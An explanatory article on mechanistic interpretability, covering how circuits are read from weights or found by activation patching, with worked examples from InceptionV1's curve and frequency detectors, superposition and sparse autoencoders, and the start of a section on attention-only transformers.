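# Evidence for circuits in neural networks, from reading weights to patching activations

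## The claim that circuits can be read, and the parts of a network it concerns

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to reverse-engineer how a trained neural network computes its outputs by explaining what each part does. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, made up of internal parts and the connections between them, that carries out one piece of the computation. In 2020 a group at OpenAI claimed that people can read circuits from a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and offered examples from an image classifier. Language models have been harder to read from their weights, and most of what researchers know about their circuits comes from running the model on chosen inputs and observing or changing its internal activations.

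### One small neuron

A neural network's weights are numbers learned during training, and they stay the same afterwards whatever the input. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they differ from input to input.

A neuron multiplies the activations of earlier neurons by its weights, adds the products and a constant (the bias, which training also sets), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. In the image models discussed here, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear function between them, successive layers would be equivalent to a single matrix multiplication.

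A hypothetical neuron has three inputs, which respond to windows, wheels and fur. Their weights are 2, 1 and −3, and the neuron's bias is −1.

| Picture | Windows (weight 2) | Wheels (weight 1) | Fur (weight −3) | Sum, with bias | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parked car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A dog at a window | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

A reader can learn almost nothing from the numbers 2, 1 and −3 alone. With labels, they describe a crude car detector, and the reader can calculate its response to untested pictures. For example, wheels at strength 3 and nothing else would give 3 − 1 = 2. Olah (2022) makes the same point in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* with the line of code y = x + 5, which is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Understanding a weight likewise requires understanding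 the activations it connects.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

A convolutional network runs the same detectors at every position in an image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* shows the activations of one layer as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channel, meaning the detector. The weights between two layers then depend on the input channel, the output channel, and the horizontal and vertical offset between the two neurons. Fixing the two channels leaves a small grid of weights, 5 by 5 for instance, that a person can look at directly. A positive entry means that the earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at that offset, and a negative entry means that it inhibits it.

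The transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, has more parts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) in an embedding matrix. That vector starts a running sum called the residual stream, and each token position has its own stream. Every later layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, computes something, and adds the result back. All communication between layers goes through the stream. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

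Attention layers and MLP layers take turns. An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and their job is to move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head scores every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares $a_{i,j}$ that add up to 1. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, the head then adds to the stream at position $i$ the vector

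$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_V W_O ,$$

where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are weight matrices. The literature often calls the shares "attention weights", which invites confusion. They are activations, since the model computes them afresh for each input with the help of other matrices.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the transformer's neurons, the nearest thing it has to the car detector in the table. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

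Most models apply layer normalization to the stream before each layer. They subtract the vector's mean, divide by its standard deviation, and then scale and shift each entry by learned constants. Newer models such as Llama 2 skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. Only the divisor, which depends on the input, makes this step nonlinear. Analysts commonly treat the divisor as a constant so that they can fold the rest of the operation into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalization out of their equations.

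After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. The stream is a sum and the unembedding is a matrix multiplication, so each logit is also a sum. Ferrando and colleagues write it with one term for each attention head, each MLP layer and the original embedding. An analyst can therefore calculate how much a given head added directly to a given token's logit, although each term still depends on what earlier layers computed.

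### The claim of 2020

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims about neural networks, all of which they called speculative. They modelled them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Their first claim is that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, meaning single neurons or weighted combinations of neurons. Their third is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This section concerns the second: "Features are connected by weights, forming circuits." They add that these circuits "can also be rigorously studied and understood", and later write, "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights."

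Their examples came from InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons. Distill, the online journal that published the work, considered that few enough for a group to go through one by one. The best-developed example concerned neurons that detect curves. Inspecting weights beyond the first layer was unusual at the time. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) wrote that as far as they knew, nobody had previously mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. They found this neglect odd because people who study artificial networks can see how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits, while a neuroscientist with a complete wiring diagram of a brain would still know neither.

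Olah and colleagues used "rigorously" in a testable sense. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. For the invented neuron, the prediction would be that setting the fur weight to zero makes it fire at strength 1 for the dog at the window, and this would be correct. Olah and colleagues accepted that statements of this kind cover far less than the behaviour of a whole model, and hoped that with enough effort researchers could break statements about the whole model down into these smaller ones. They also conceded that even the curve detectors had many small weights whose role they did not understand.

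### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Labelling neurons is often harder than the table makes it look. One InceptionV1 neuron fires for cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues ruled out a subtle property common to all of them. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called polysemantic, and they make weights much harder to read. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider separately.

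Language models seem to be worse in this respect. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, a much smaller and older OpenAI model. Short explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. GPT-4's limitations may account for some of that failure, but the figure is very low.

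One explanation is superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. An n-dimensional space can fit only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n, and a network can use those. In InceptionV1, for example, a neuron in one of the middle layers detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, rather than keeping a dedicated car neuron. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still distinguish the two.

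In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect deliberately by training small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active nearly all the time, the network represented only the two most important. It represented more when features were rarely active, but they then interfered with one another. If five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also registers at about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) on each neighbour. A negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove a signal that weak, provided few features are active at once.

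Researchers observe polysemanticity in individual neurons, whereas superposition is a hypothesis about how the network stores features. The hypothesis applies equally to the residual stream, which has no neurons. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's output, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean something. Researchers have to find the directions that correspond to features before they can interpret a weight there.

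### Two things "readable" can mean

The second claim does not specify how researchers would "rigorously study and understand" a circuit, so any method that works would count. Requiring them to read an algorithm off the weights is stricter, and in practice they can understand a circuit without doing so.

On the stronger meaning, someone who has labelled the features can work out from the weights alone what the network would do on any input. A 2026 research note, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, describes this as the ambition to read a network like a computer program, with a description that holds in every context. Olah argues that this matters because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, so nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of them. The weights, even hundreds of billions of them, are a finite description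 of what the network does on every input. Someone who understood them could predict behaviour on inputs unlike any tested, and the result of an edit before making it.

The claim depends heavily on the condition about labels. In the InceptionV1 work, the researchers got the labels largely by running the network. They adjusted images until a neuron fired strongly, and collected photographs that made it fire. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes a purer version of the task, closer to reading a program than to observing a computation, in which a language model receives another network's weights as text and cannot run that network.

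On the weaker meaning, researchers can understand a network's computation on given inputs by running the network and intervening in it. They can then predict what will happen on those inputs, and presumably on similar ones, if they remove or alter a part. How far the account extends to other inputs needs separate evidence. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) makes a related criticism of methods that fit simpler functions to a network's activations. It says the results make it hard to predict behaviour on a different distribution of inputs, or to know which weights to edit for a desired change. The paper was promoting an alternative that works on the weights, but researchers should be able to make both kinds of prediction if circuits can be read in the stronger sense.

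### Three kinds of evidence

Someone can find the −3 from fur by inspecting the invented neuron's weights, without using any pictures, but the weights alone don't show whether it ever matters. If fur and windows never appeared together in real photographs, the −3 would have almost no effect, even though it would look just as important.

An experimenter who intervenes on activations starts from a picture. For the dog at the window, changing the fur activation from 1 to 0 raises the neuron's output from 0 to 1, so fur was suppressing it. For the parked car, the same intervention has no effect because fur was already at 0, and an experimenter who tried only cars would conclude that fur plays no part. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey, defines the measured effect as the output with the activation replaced minus the output without the replacement, and treats such methods as the gold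 standard for locating the parts responsible for a behaviour. The replacement may be zero, which is one form of ablation, or a value from another run of the model, as in activation patching. However, *Weight Patching* (2026) warns that a module's importance in activation space does not establish that its own parameters implement the capability. The module may only be passing on what an earlier one computed.

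Attribution divides an output among the parts that fed into it. The simplest version multiplies each activation by the weight it passes through, so for the dog at the window, windows get 2 × 1 = 2 and fur gets −3 × 1 = −3. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a similar product for features in a language model, where one factor comes from the weights and is the same for every input, and the other is the activation on a particular input. One of their methods uses weights to propose tokens that should activate a feature, then runs the model and keeps only the tokens that do, because weights alone can mislead when a feature depends on context. They write that much of a transformer's behaviour depends on context and that weights alone cannot explain it. *Circuit Tracing* replaces some of a model's layers with a more interpretable substitute, then uses attribution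 to build a graph of the model's computation on one prompt.

Attribution and intervention can give different results even for a single neuron. Fur's attribution for the dog picture is −3, but removing fur raises the output by only 1 because the ReLU had already set the negative sum to zero.

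## Reading curve and frequency detectors from the weights of InceptionV1

In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divided reverse engineering into two difficult steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then the weights that connect them. He estimated that the group at OpenAI understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage of the early layers.

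Those early layers end with conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, in that order, and the mixed4 layers (4a to 4e) come next. Researchers name a neuron by its layer and channel, as in mixed3b 379. They use "neuron" for the detector in general, wherever in the image it is applied.

### Labels come from images

The first step relies on images. In feature visualization, a program starts with random noise and adjusts the image until a neuron fires strongly. Each change raises the activation, so the resulting pattern must cause the neuron to fire rather than merely correlate with its firing. Researchers compare the result with dataset examples, the photographs that make the neuron fire.

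Each method compensates for a weakness in the other. Photographs of dog heads make mixed4b 409 fire, but they might also activate a detector for snouts or for the fur on dogs' heads. Feature visualization produced a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which supports the dog-head label. The synthetic image might show only one of several things the neuron responds to, so researchers generate a batch of images at once and reward differences between them.

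The second step starts with a chosen neuron and its incoming weights. If the neuron has 200 input channels and a 5-by-5 window, it has 5,000 weights. The researchers usually pick the input channels with the largest weights and display each channel's grid of weights next to its feature visualization. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares the visualizations to variable names and the weights to a program's code. A wrong name would make the code misleading too, and Olah does not treat the names as decisive evidence of what a neuron does.

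### How the curve detectors work

Ten neurons in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, each in its own range of orientations. They get their input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a. The grid below shows invented weights from an early curve detector to a later one, both of which respond to arches.

| | Far left | Left | Centre | Right | Far right |
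|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Upper | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The positive weights form an arch. If a large arch in the image makes the early detector fire at strength 1 in the seven places with positive weights, the later neuron receives 8. If the same arch sits one row lower, the neuron receives only 1, because most of the early detector's activity now falls on zeros and a negative weight. A scatter of small arches would also give the neuron little input, for the same reason.

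Olah and colleagues found this pattern in the real weights, with a curve of positive values surrounded by small negative or zero ones. They interpret it as detecting a "tangent curve" at each point along the larger curve. The weights from an early detector for the opposite orientation are negative at the same places, so an upside-down arch suppresses the later neuron. When the early and later detectors have close but not identical orientations, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the orientations agree better.

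A later detector tuned to a different angle has a grid of weights with much the same shape, rotated to match. Olah and colleagues call such a circuit equivariant, meaning that rotating the input moves the activity to another member of the family, and the connections follow the same rotation. Understanding one member therefore provides most of the explanation for the others.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves.

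| Argument | What the researchers did | What they found | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimized images to make the neurons fire | Curves appeared reliably | Images |
| Dataset examples | Collected photographs by strength of firing | Strong firing went with curves at the expected angle, moderate firing with poorer ones | Images |
| Synthetic examples | Drew curves with varied angles, curvatures and backgrounds | The neurons fired only near the expected angle, and not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners | Images |
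| Joint tuning | Rotated photographs that made one neuron fire | As one neuron stopped firing, the next in the family began | Images |
| Implementation | Inspected the weights into the neurons | The large weights form a curve-detecting algorithm | Weights |
| Use | Inspected the weights out of them | Detectors for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use them as expected | Weights |
| Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand | The new neurons behaved much like the trained ones | Weights |

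The four arguments from images don't explain how the network detects curves. The other three address how it does so. They also help check the labels, because a neuron with a second, unrelated use would presumably have some strong connections that made no sense for curves. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they claimed only that any other stimulus must be uncommon or cause weaker activation.

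The curve-detector label fits mixed3b 379 very well when the neuron fires strongly, but fits its average behaviour less well. The neuron fires at about 11% of positions across the dataset, mostly weakly, and these weak activations are the hardest to reconcile with the label. When one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total activation. Some of the remainder reflects labelling mistakes, since a closer look at what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves that the researcher had missed.

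### Rebuilding one circuit and breaking another

It is easy to invent a plausible explanation for a grid of weights, so the group looked for ways to check their explanations. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) used the ideas they had found in the weights to build a curve-detecting network from scratch. A small Python program set about 50,000 parameters for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Olah called this a clean-room reimplementation, a term for rewriting software from a description of what it does without copying its code.

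The program's rules are short. The first neurons are Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular angle. Crude line detectors combine these filters and feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, which feed the final curve detectors. At each stage, a neuron gets positive weights from detectors of simpler shapes that lie along the tangent of its own shape. The program repeats each design at many angles. By one estimate, this symmetry reduces what a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, which helps explain how anyone could account for 50,000 parameters.

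Cammarata and colleagues compared the two networks by drawing synthetic curves and measuring how both sets of neurons responded. They described the match qualitatively, reporting that the handwritten neurons approximated the trained ones across a range of radii and orientations. *Zoom In* also describes it qualitatively, saying that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the originals.

InceptionV1's curve neurons respond in much the same way whatever the colour, brightness or texture of a curve, but those in the handwritten network lacked this robustness. The main rules were enough to reproduce a neuron's response to clean drawings. Some of the weights that those rules leave out presumably help the trained network classify photographs.

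A successful rebuild also can't show that the original works the same way, since two different programs can produce the same output. Here the evidence is persuasive in combination, because the group had already seen the tangent pattern in the trained weights and the rebuild showed that this pattern is enough to detect curves.

The second test involved a circuit for dog heads that spans four layers. Over three of them, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, and each pathway inhibits the other. Both pathways excite later neurons, which therefore respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues call this "unioning over cases". The arrangement surprised them because a network could detect dog heads from a jumble of eyes, fur and snout while ignoring their positions.

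The weights also contain spatial detail. A head detector excites the neuron for a right-facing head with a neck only on the side where the head should be. At the union step, the regions of excitation extend in different directions for left-facing and right-facing heads, so that the snout ends up in the same place.

If this account is right, removing the right-facing neurons should harm the recognition of right-facing animals in particular. Olah reported this result in his 2020 talk, saying that the network misclassified animals facing right after the researchers removed the right-facing head-and-neck detector. The prediction could have failed, because Olah and colleagues had noted that more direct pathways also carry information about parts of the head to the later detectors, and these might have made up for the loss.

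The edit tested only part of the account, though, because someone who knew the neuron's label from photographs might have predicted the same outcome without seeing any weights. Changing a single connection would be a better test of the weights. For example, one could remove the inhibition between the pathways and check whether the left-facing neurons begin to respond to right-facing dogs.

### High-low frequency detectors

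People expected a vision model to have curve detectors because neuroscientists had already found neurons of this kind in animals. A researcher who expects curves might read them into ambiguous weights.

Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021), in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, studied a family of neurons that nobody had predicted. Fifteen neurons in mixed3a fire when one side of their window has high spatial frequency (fine detail, such as feathers) and the other has low spatial frequency (a smooth or blurred area). Photographs that excite them include a hummingbird's head against an out-of-focus background and the latticework of a microphone. An object's edge often produces this contrast, but the neurons also fire where no object ends, such as at the text of a watermark or where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen.

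Schubert and colleagues drew test images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied the angle of the boundary and the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles, and together the family covered the full circle.

These tests don't show how the high-low frequency detectors become sensitive to orientation. One possibility is that neurons in the previous layer detect fine or smooth texture regardless of angle, and the high-low detectors acquire an orientation by receiving excitation from them on one side and inhibition on the other. Schubert and colleagues call this Invariant→Equivariant. The other possibility, Equivariant→Equivariant, is that the earlier neurons already detect a directional contrast and the later ones inherit it.

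The two hypotheses imply different weights. If the earlier neurons have no preferred orientation, every high-low frequency detector should use the same inputs, with the spatial pattern of weights rotated to match the detector's orientation. If the earlier neurons do have a preferred orientation, detectors at different angles should rely on different inputs. For a vertical boundary detector, the weights from an input that already detects vertical contrast should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the grid.

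The weights supported the Invariant→Equivariant hypothesis. Most of the inputs from conv2d2 to mixed3a 110 fall into two groups, one that excites it on the left and inhibits it on the right, and one that does the reverse. The same two groups appeared for every high-low frequency detector. Neurons in one group respond to fine textures, and neurons in the other respond to smooth ones.

In a simplified detector, fine texture has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, and smooth texture has the opposite weights. An image that is fine on the left and smooth on the right gives 1 + 1 = 2. Its mirror image gives −2, which the ReLU turns into zero. Fine texture on both sides gives 1 − 1 = 0. Rotating the pattern of weights would produce a detector for another angle from the same inputs.

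Schubert and colleagues then checked the two groups with a matrix factorization. Write $W_{p,c,n}$ for the weight from input channel $c$, at position $p$ in the window, to high-low detector $n$. They approximated it as

$$W_{p,c,n} \approx S^{H}_{p,n}\,H_c + S^{L}_{p,n}\,L_c .$$

$H$ and $L$ are lists with one number per input channel, and all the detectors share them. Each detector has its own maps, $S^{H}$ and $S^{L}$, which show where the corresponding list excites or inhibits it. The method is called one-sided non-negative matrix factorization because the entries of $H$ and $L$ can't be negative, but those of the maps can.

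Feature visualization of the two lists produced a generic fine texture for one and a generic smooth texture for the other, although no step in the procedure refers to frequency. For inputs from conv2d2, the five largest entries range from 0.93 to 0.55 in the high-frequency list and from 0.44 to 0.34 in the low-frequency list, so no single neuron accounts for either factor. The two maps for each detector are nearly opposite, with smooth texture inhibiting the detector where fine texture excites it. When Schubert and colleagues tested the factors on synthetic textures, both responded to frequency and were mostly insensitive to angle.

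The weights from conv2d2 181 to mixed3a 70 matched the high-frequency pattern, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. This input had looked like an exception because it responds to texture contrast and appears to have spatial structure of its own. It could have supplied mixed3a 70 with a ready-made orientation, in which case its weights should have formed the central stripe. Schubert and colleagues suggested that conv2d2 181 may simply fire more for fine textures. Someone looking only at images might well have assigned it the wrong role.

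InceptionV1's design may partly explain why the factors came out so cleanly. Between conv2d2 and mixed3a, the network passes its channels through a narrow layer whose structure is much like that of the factorization. Schubert and colleagues therefore tried the analysis on other networks, including some without the narrow layer, and again found one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor in AlexNet, a version of InceptionV3 and a version of ResNetV2-50.

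The frequency detectors themselves also recur across networks. Schubert and colleagues found them 29% of the way through AlexNet and ResNetV2-50, and 33% of the way through InceptionV4 and InceptionV1. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on pictures of places instead of objects. Olah and colleagues reported curve detectors in several networks but called their evidence for universality anecdotal. The evidence for frequency detectors is stronger because it covers how the detectors get their inputs as well as the detectors themselves.

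Mixed3b uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to detect the boundaries of objects. Schubert and colleagues ranked the mixed3b neurons by the overall size of their weights from the high-low family, and eight of the top twenty took part in some kind of boundary detection. Mixed3b 345, for example, responds to vertical boundaries. It is strongly excited by high-low detectors for a vertical change in frequency, whichever side has the higher frequency, and also by edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines. Strong inhibitory weights can indicate where an object should continue without a break.

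### What the displayed weights leave out

The grids in these studies often show expanded weights, which are computed from the weights the network stores. Many InceptionV1 neurons, including the curve detectors, sit behind a bottleneck, in which a 1-by-1 convolution combines the input channels into a much smaller number and a 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 convolution then takes those as input. Bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic because so much information has to pass through so few of them. To avoid labeling them, researchers multiply the two sets of weights and display the resulting connections from the wider layer before the bottleneck.

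If $U_{c,k}$ connects input channel $c$ to bottleneck channel $k$, and $V_{p,k,n}$ connects that channel at position $p$ to neuron $n$, the expanded weight is

$$E_{p,c,n} = \sum_k U_{c,k}\,V_{p,k,n} .$$

The real network applies a ReLU at each bottleneck channel before it uses $V$. When a channel's sum is negative, nothing passes along that route, but the expanded weight still includes it. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that their grids ignore one ReLU, so even the standard example of reading weights involves an approximation. The omission seems to do little harm for curves, because the pattern is so regular and the rebuilt network behaves so much like the original.

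The same method can span several layers. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss and colleagues usually calculate expanded weights by taking gradients through the model, with every nonlinear operation removed or replaced by the closest linear one. This sometimes reveals a simpler structure. For instance, Mixed3b 208 combines many neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. Expanding its weights one layer further back shows that these inputs together detect an absence of colour in the centre of the window.

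At boundary detectors, the method fails badly. Let $a$ be the amount of fine texture on the left of a window and $b$ the amount on the right. One high-low detector computes ReLU(a − b), its mirror image computes ReLU(b − a), and a boundary detector adds them:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a).$$

| Image | a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, smooth right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
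| Smooth left, fine right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine on both sides | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smooth on both sides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two routes lead from $a$ to $B$. The weights along the first are 1 and 1, with product 1, and the weights along the second are −1 and 1, with product −1. The expanded weight from $a$ is the sum of these products, which is zero. The expanded weight from $b$ is also zero, so anyone who had only the expanded weights would conclude that neither texture affects the boundary detector.

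$B$ equals the absolute difference between $a$ and $b$. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 increases $B$ by 1 when $b$ is 0 and decreases it by 1 when $b$ is 1. These effects occur on different images, and adding them together hides both because they cancel.

Voss and colleagues found this cancellation at mixed3b 345. Neurons two layers back, such as conv2d2 89, strongly influence the high-low frequency detectors that feed into mixed3b 345, but that influence cancels out in the expanded weights from conv2d2 89 to mixed3b 345.

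In this case a reader can recover the algorithm by looking at the middle layer, because the high-low detectors have clear labels. That is harder when the middle neurons are polysemantic, which is a common reason for skipping them. Voss and colleagues mention other remedies. One is to find the largest gradient that any input could produce between the two neurons, which would be 1 in the example. Others are to take the gradient on a particular image, or to collect gradients over many images and factor them into typical cases. The last two depend on the chosen images, so they lose some of the independence from inputs that made weights attractive.

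Researchers generally start with the largest weights and stop when it becomes impractical to continue, so a long tail of small weights goes unexamined. Together, small weights can have a large effect. If all inputs are active at strength 1, a thousand with weights of 0.01 contribute as much as five with weights of 2. Voss and colleagues said they did not know how much these small weights matter, but that it could be a lot, given polysemantic neurons. Some may also be interference weights, which exist only because features share neurons.

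Factorization makes the numbers more manageable but has drawbacks. The basic method puts high-to-low and low-to-high detectors into a single component when applied to a boundary detector, and that component is hard to analyse. The network applies its ReLUs to neurons, not to the researcher's factors, so the arithmetic becomes messier beyond one layer. And if every neuron has its own factors, there is no common vocabulary for describing the whole model.

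### The missing curve detectors

The OpenAI researchers treated the ten curve neurons as a family that covers every orientation, but they saw noticeable gaps in the coverage. They suggested that these were partly due to "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, returned to the question with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild another network's activations from a larger set of directions, only a few of which it uses at a time. It approximates an activation vector $x$ as

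$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, $f_i(x)$ is its strength on this input and $b$ is a constant vector. A penalty during training keeps most of the strengths at zero. If a layer really stores features as overlapping combinations of neurons, the directions may correspond to those features better than single neurons do. Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ImageNet photographs, 5 billion of them per layer, and labelled the resulting features with feature visualizations and dataset examples.

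Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the angles that no neuron covered. They passed the same synthetic-curve test that the OpenAI group had used on neurons. The network could evidently detect curves at these angles, but anyone inspecting neurons one at a time would have missed it.

The double-curve neuron mixed3b 359 split mainly into three features. Two were ordinary curve detectors, one for each angle, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of the single-curve features rose. This fits Gorton's suspicion but doesn't confirm it, because the penalty itself influences which features the autoencoder learns.

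Other neurons split in similar ways. Mixed3b 376 responds to boundaries, especially with fur on one side, and the autoencoder separated it into a general boundary detector and one for fur at the same angle. Gorton offered these as examples and did not systematically study how common they are.

The circuits claim can, in principle, accommodate all of this. Olah and colleagues had allowed for features that combine neurons, and they gave the weight between two such directions as $n_1 W n_2^{T}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the directions and $W$ is the matrix of weights between the layers. But the result can look quite different from the weights between individual neurons.

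Suppose an earlier neuron connects to two later ones with weights 0.8 and −0.6. Someone reading neuron by neuron would report one strong excitation and one strong inhibition. But if the later layer's features are the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the connection to the first feature is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0, and the connection to the second is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1. The earlier neuron excites the second feature and has no direct connection to the first, although both later neurons help to represent both features.

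The original account of the ten curve neurons probably needs only modest correction. Gorton recovered features very similar to them, and the handwritten network does not depend on the autoencoder. But these were among the cleanest neurons in the model. In his 2023 talk, Olah suggested that clean neurons represent the more common and important features, while the rarer ones are in superposition. He said that until researchers understand how the features overlap, they can't really know what the weights are doing, and unknown behaviours might appear without warning.

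The overlap also extends across branches. InceptionV1 computes its mixed layers in parallel branches with different window sizes, and the curve neurons are concentrated in the 5-by-5 branch of mixed3b. Gorton first trained an autoencoder on that branch alone, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch that suited it best. In later autoencoders trained on the whole layer, even the most concentrated features had only about 80% of their positive weight in the 5-by-5 branch, and many were best understood as spread across branches. Curve detectors were again among the most concentrated.

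A later study suggests that the number of curve detectors may be somewhat arbitrary. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict the activations for 32 versions of an image from the activations for the original. The versions were made from 16 rotations, each with and without a flip. The features for mixed3b fell into clusters that largely matched the families the OpenAI group had proposed by hand. The method also recovered their symmetries automatically. A curve feature matched itself only after a full turn, and a line feature after half a turn.

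Gorton wrote there that interpretability researchers no longer favour analysing individual neurons, and mentioned evidence that the curve features form a manifold, or continuous family. If so, the ten neurons are samples from a continuum, and a circuit diagram that shows ten separate detectors is a convenient simplification. The rotating weights would still largely fit this view, since they already follow one rule that applies at every angle.

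The autoencoders in this re-examination all learned their features from activations on photographs, not from the weights, and would presumably miss any feature that those photographs seldom trigger. In *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, Bozoukov (2025) also used ablation instead of weights to trace connections in the mixed4 layers, where polysemantic neurons had limited the original work. Bozoukov ablated the activation vector most closely related to a feature, found the vector in the next layer that changed most, and matched it to the most similar feature there.

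The resulting circuit resembles the one for dog heads. Features in mixed4b for left-facing and right-facing animals both feed a more general animal feature in mixed4c, which feeds features for dogs' fur and legs in mixed4d. The labels remain a weak point, since Bozoukov describes the mixed4c feature as a detector for animal faces in one place and for animals near the bottom of the image in another.

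## Reading attention heads from weights in small transformers

Researchers had to label InceptionV1's neurons with the help of images before they could read its weights. Most of that work is unnecessary for a transformer that has only attention layers, because every path through it starts at a token and ends at the score of a token. Multiplying the matrices along a path therefore produces a table whose rows and columns correspond to known tokens. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, used this idea in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which became the most successful reading of a transformer's weights in the early circuits work.

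"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" studied small trained models with zero, one or two attention layers and no MLP layers. A typical model had 12 heads per layer, each working in 64 dimensions, and a residual stream of 768 dimensions.

### From layers to paths

The model with no layers only looks up a token's embedding and turns it into logits. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix, and $t$ a vector with a 1 for the present token and zeros for all the others. Elhage and colleagues write vectors as columns, so matrices apply from right to left, the reverse of the order in the formula for an attention head given earlier. The logits are then

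$$W_U W_E\, t .$$

The product $W_U W_E$ is a table with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. Without attention, the model can't use any earlier token, so it can at best learn how often one token follows another. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack".

Since the residual stream is a sum, a later layer's input matrix acts on each earlier output separately. If an earlier layer writes to the stream through $W_O^{1}$ and a later one reads from it through $W_I^{2}$, the entries of the product $W_I^{2} W_O^{1}$ are the "virtual weights" connecting them, however many layers lie in between.

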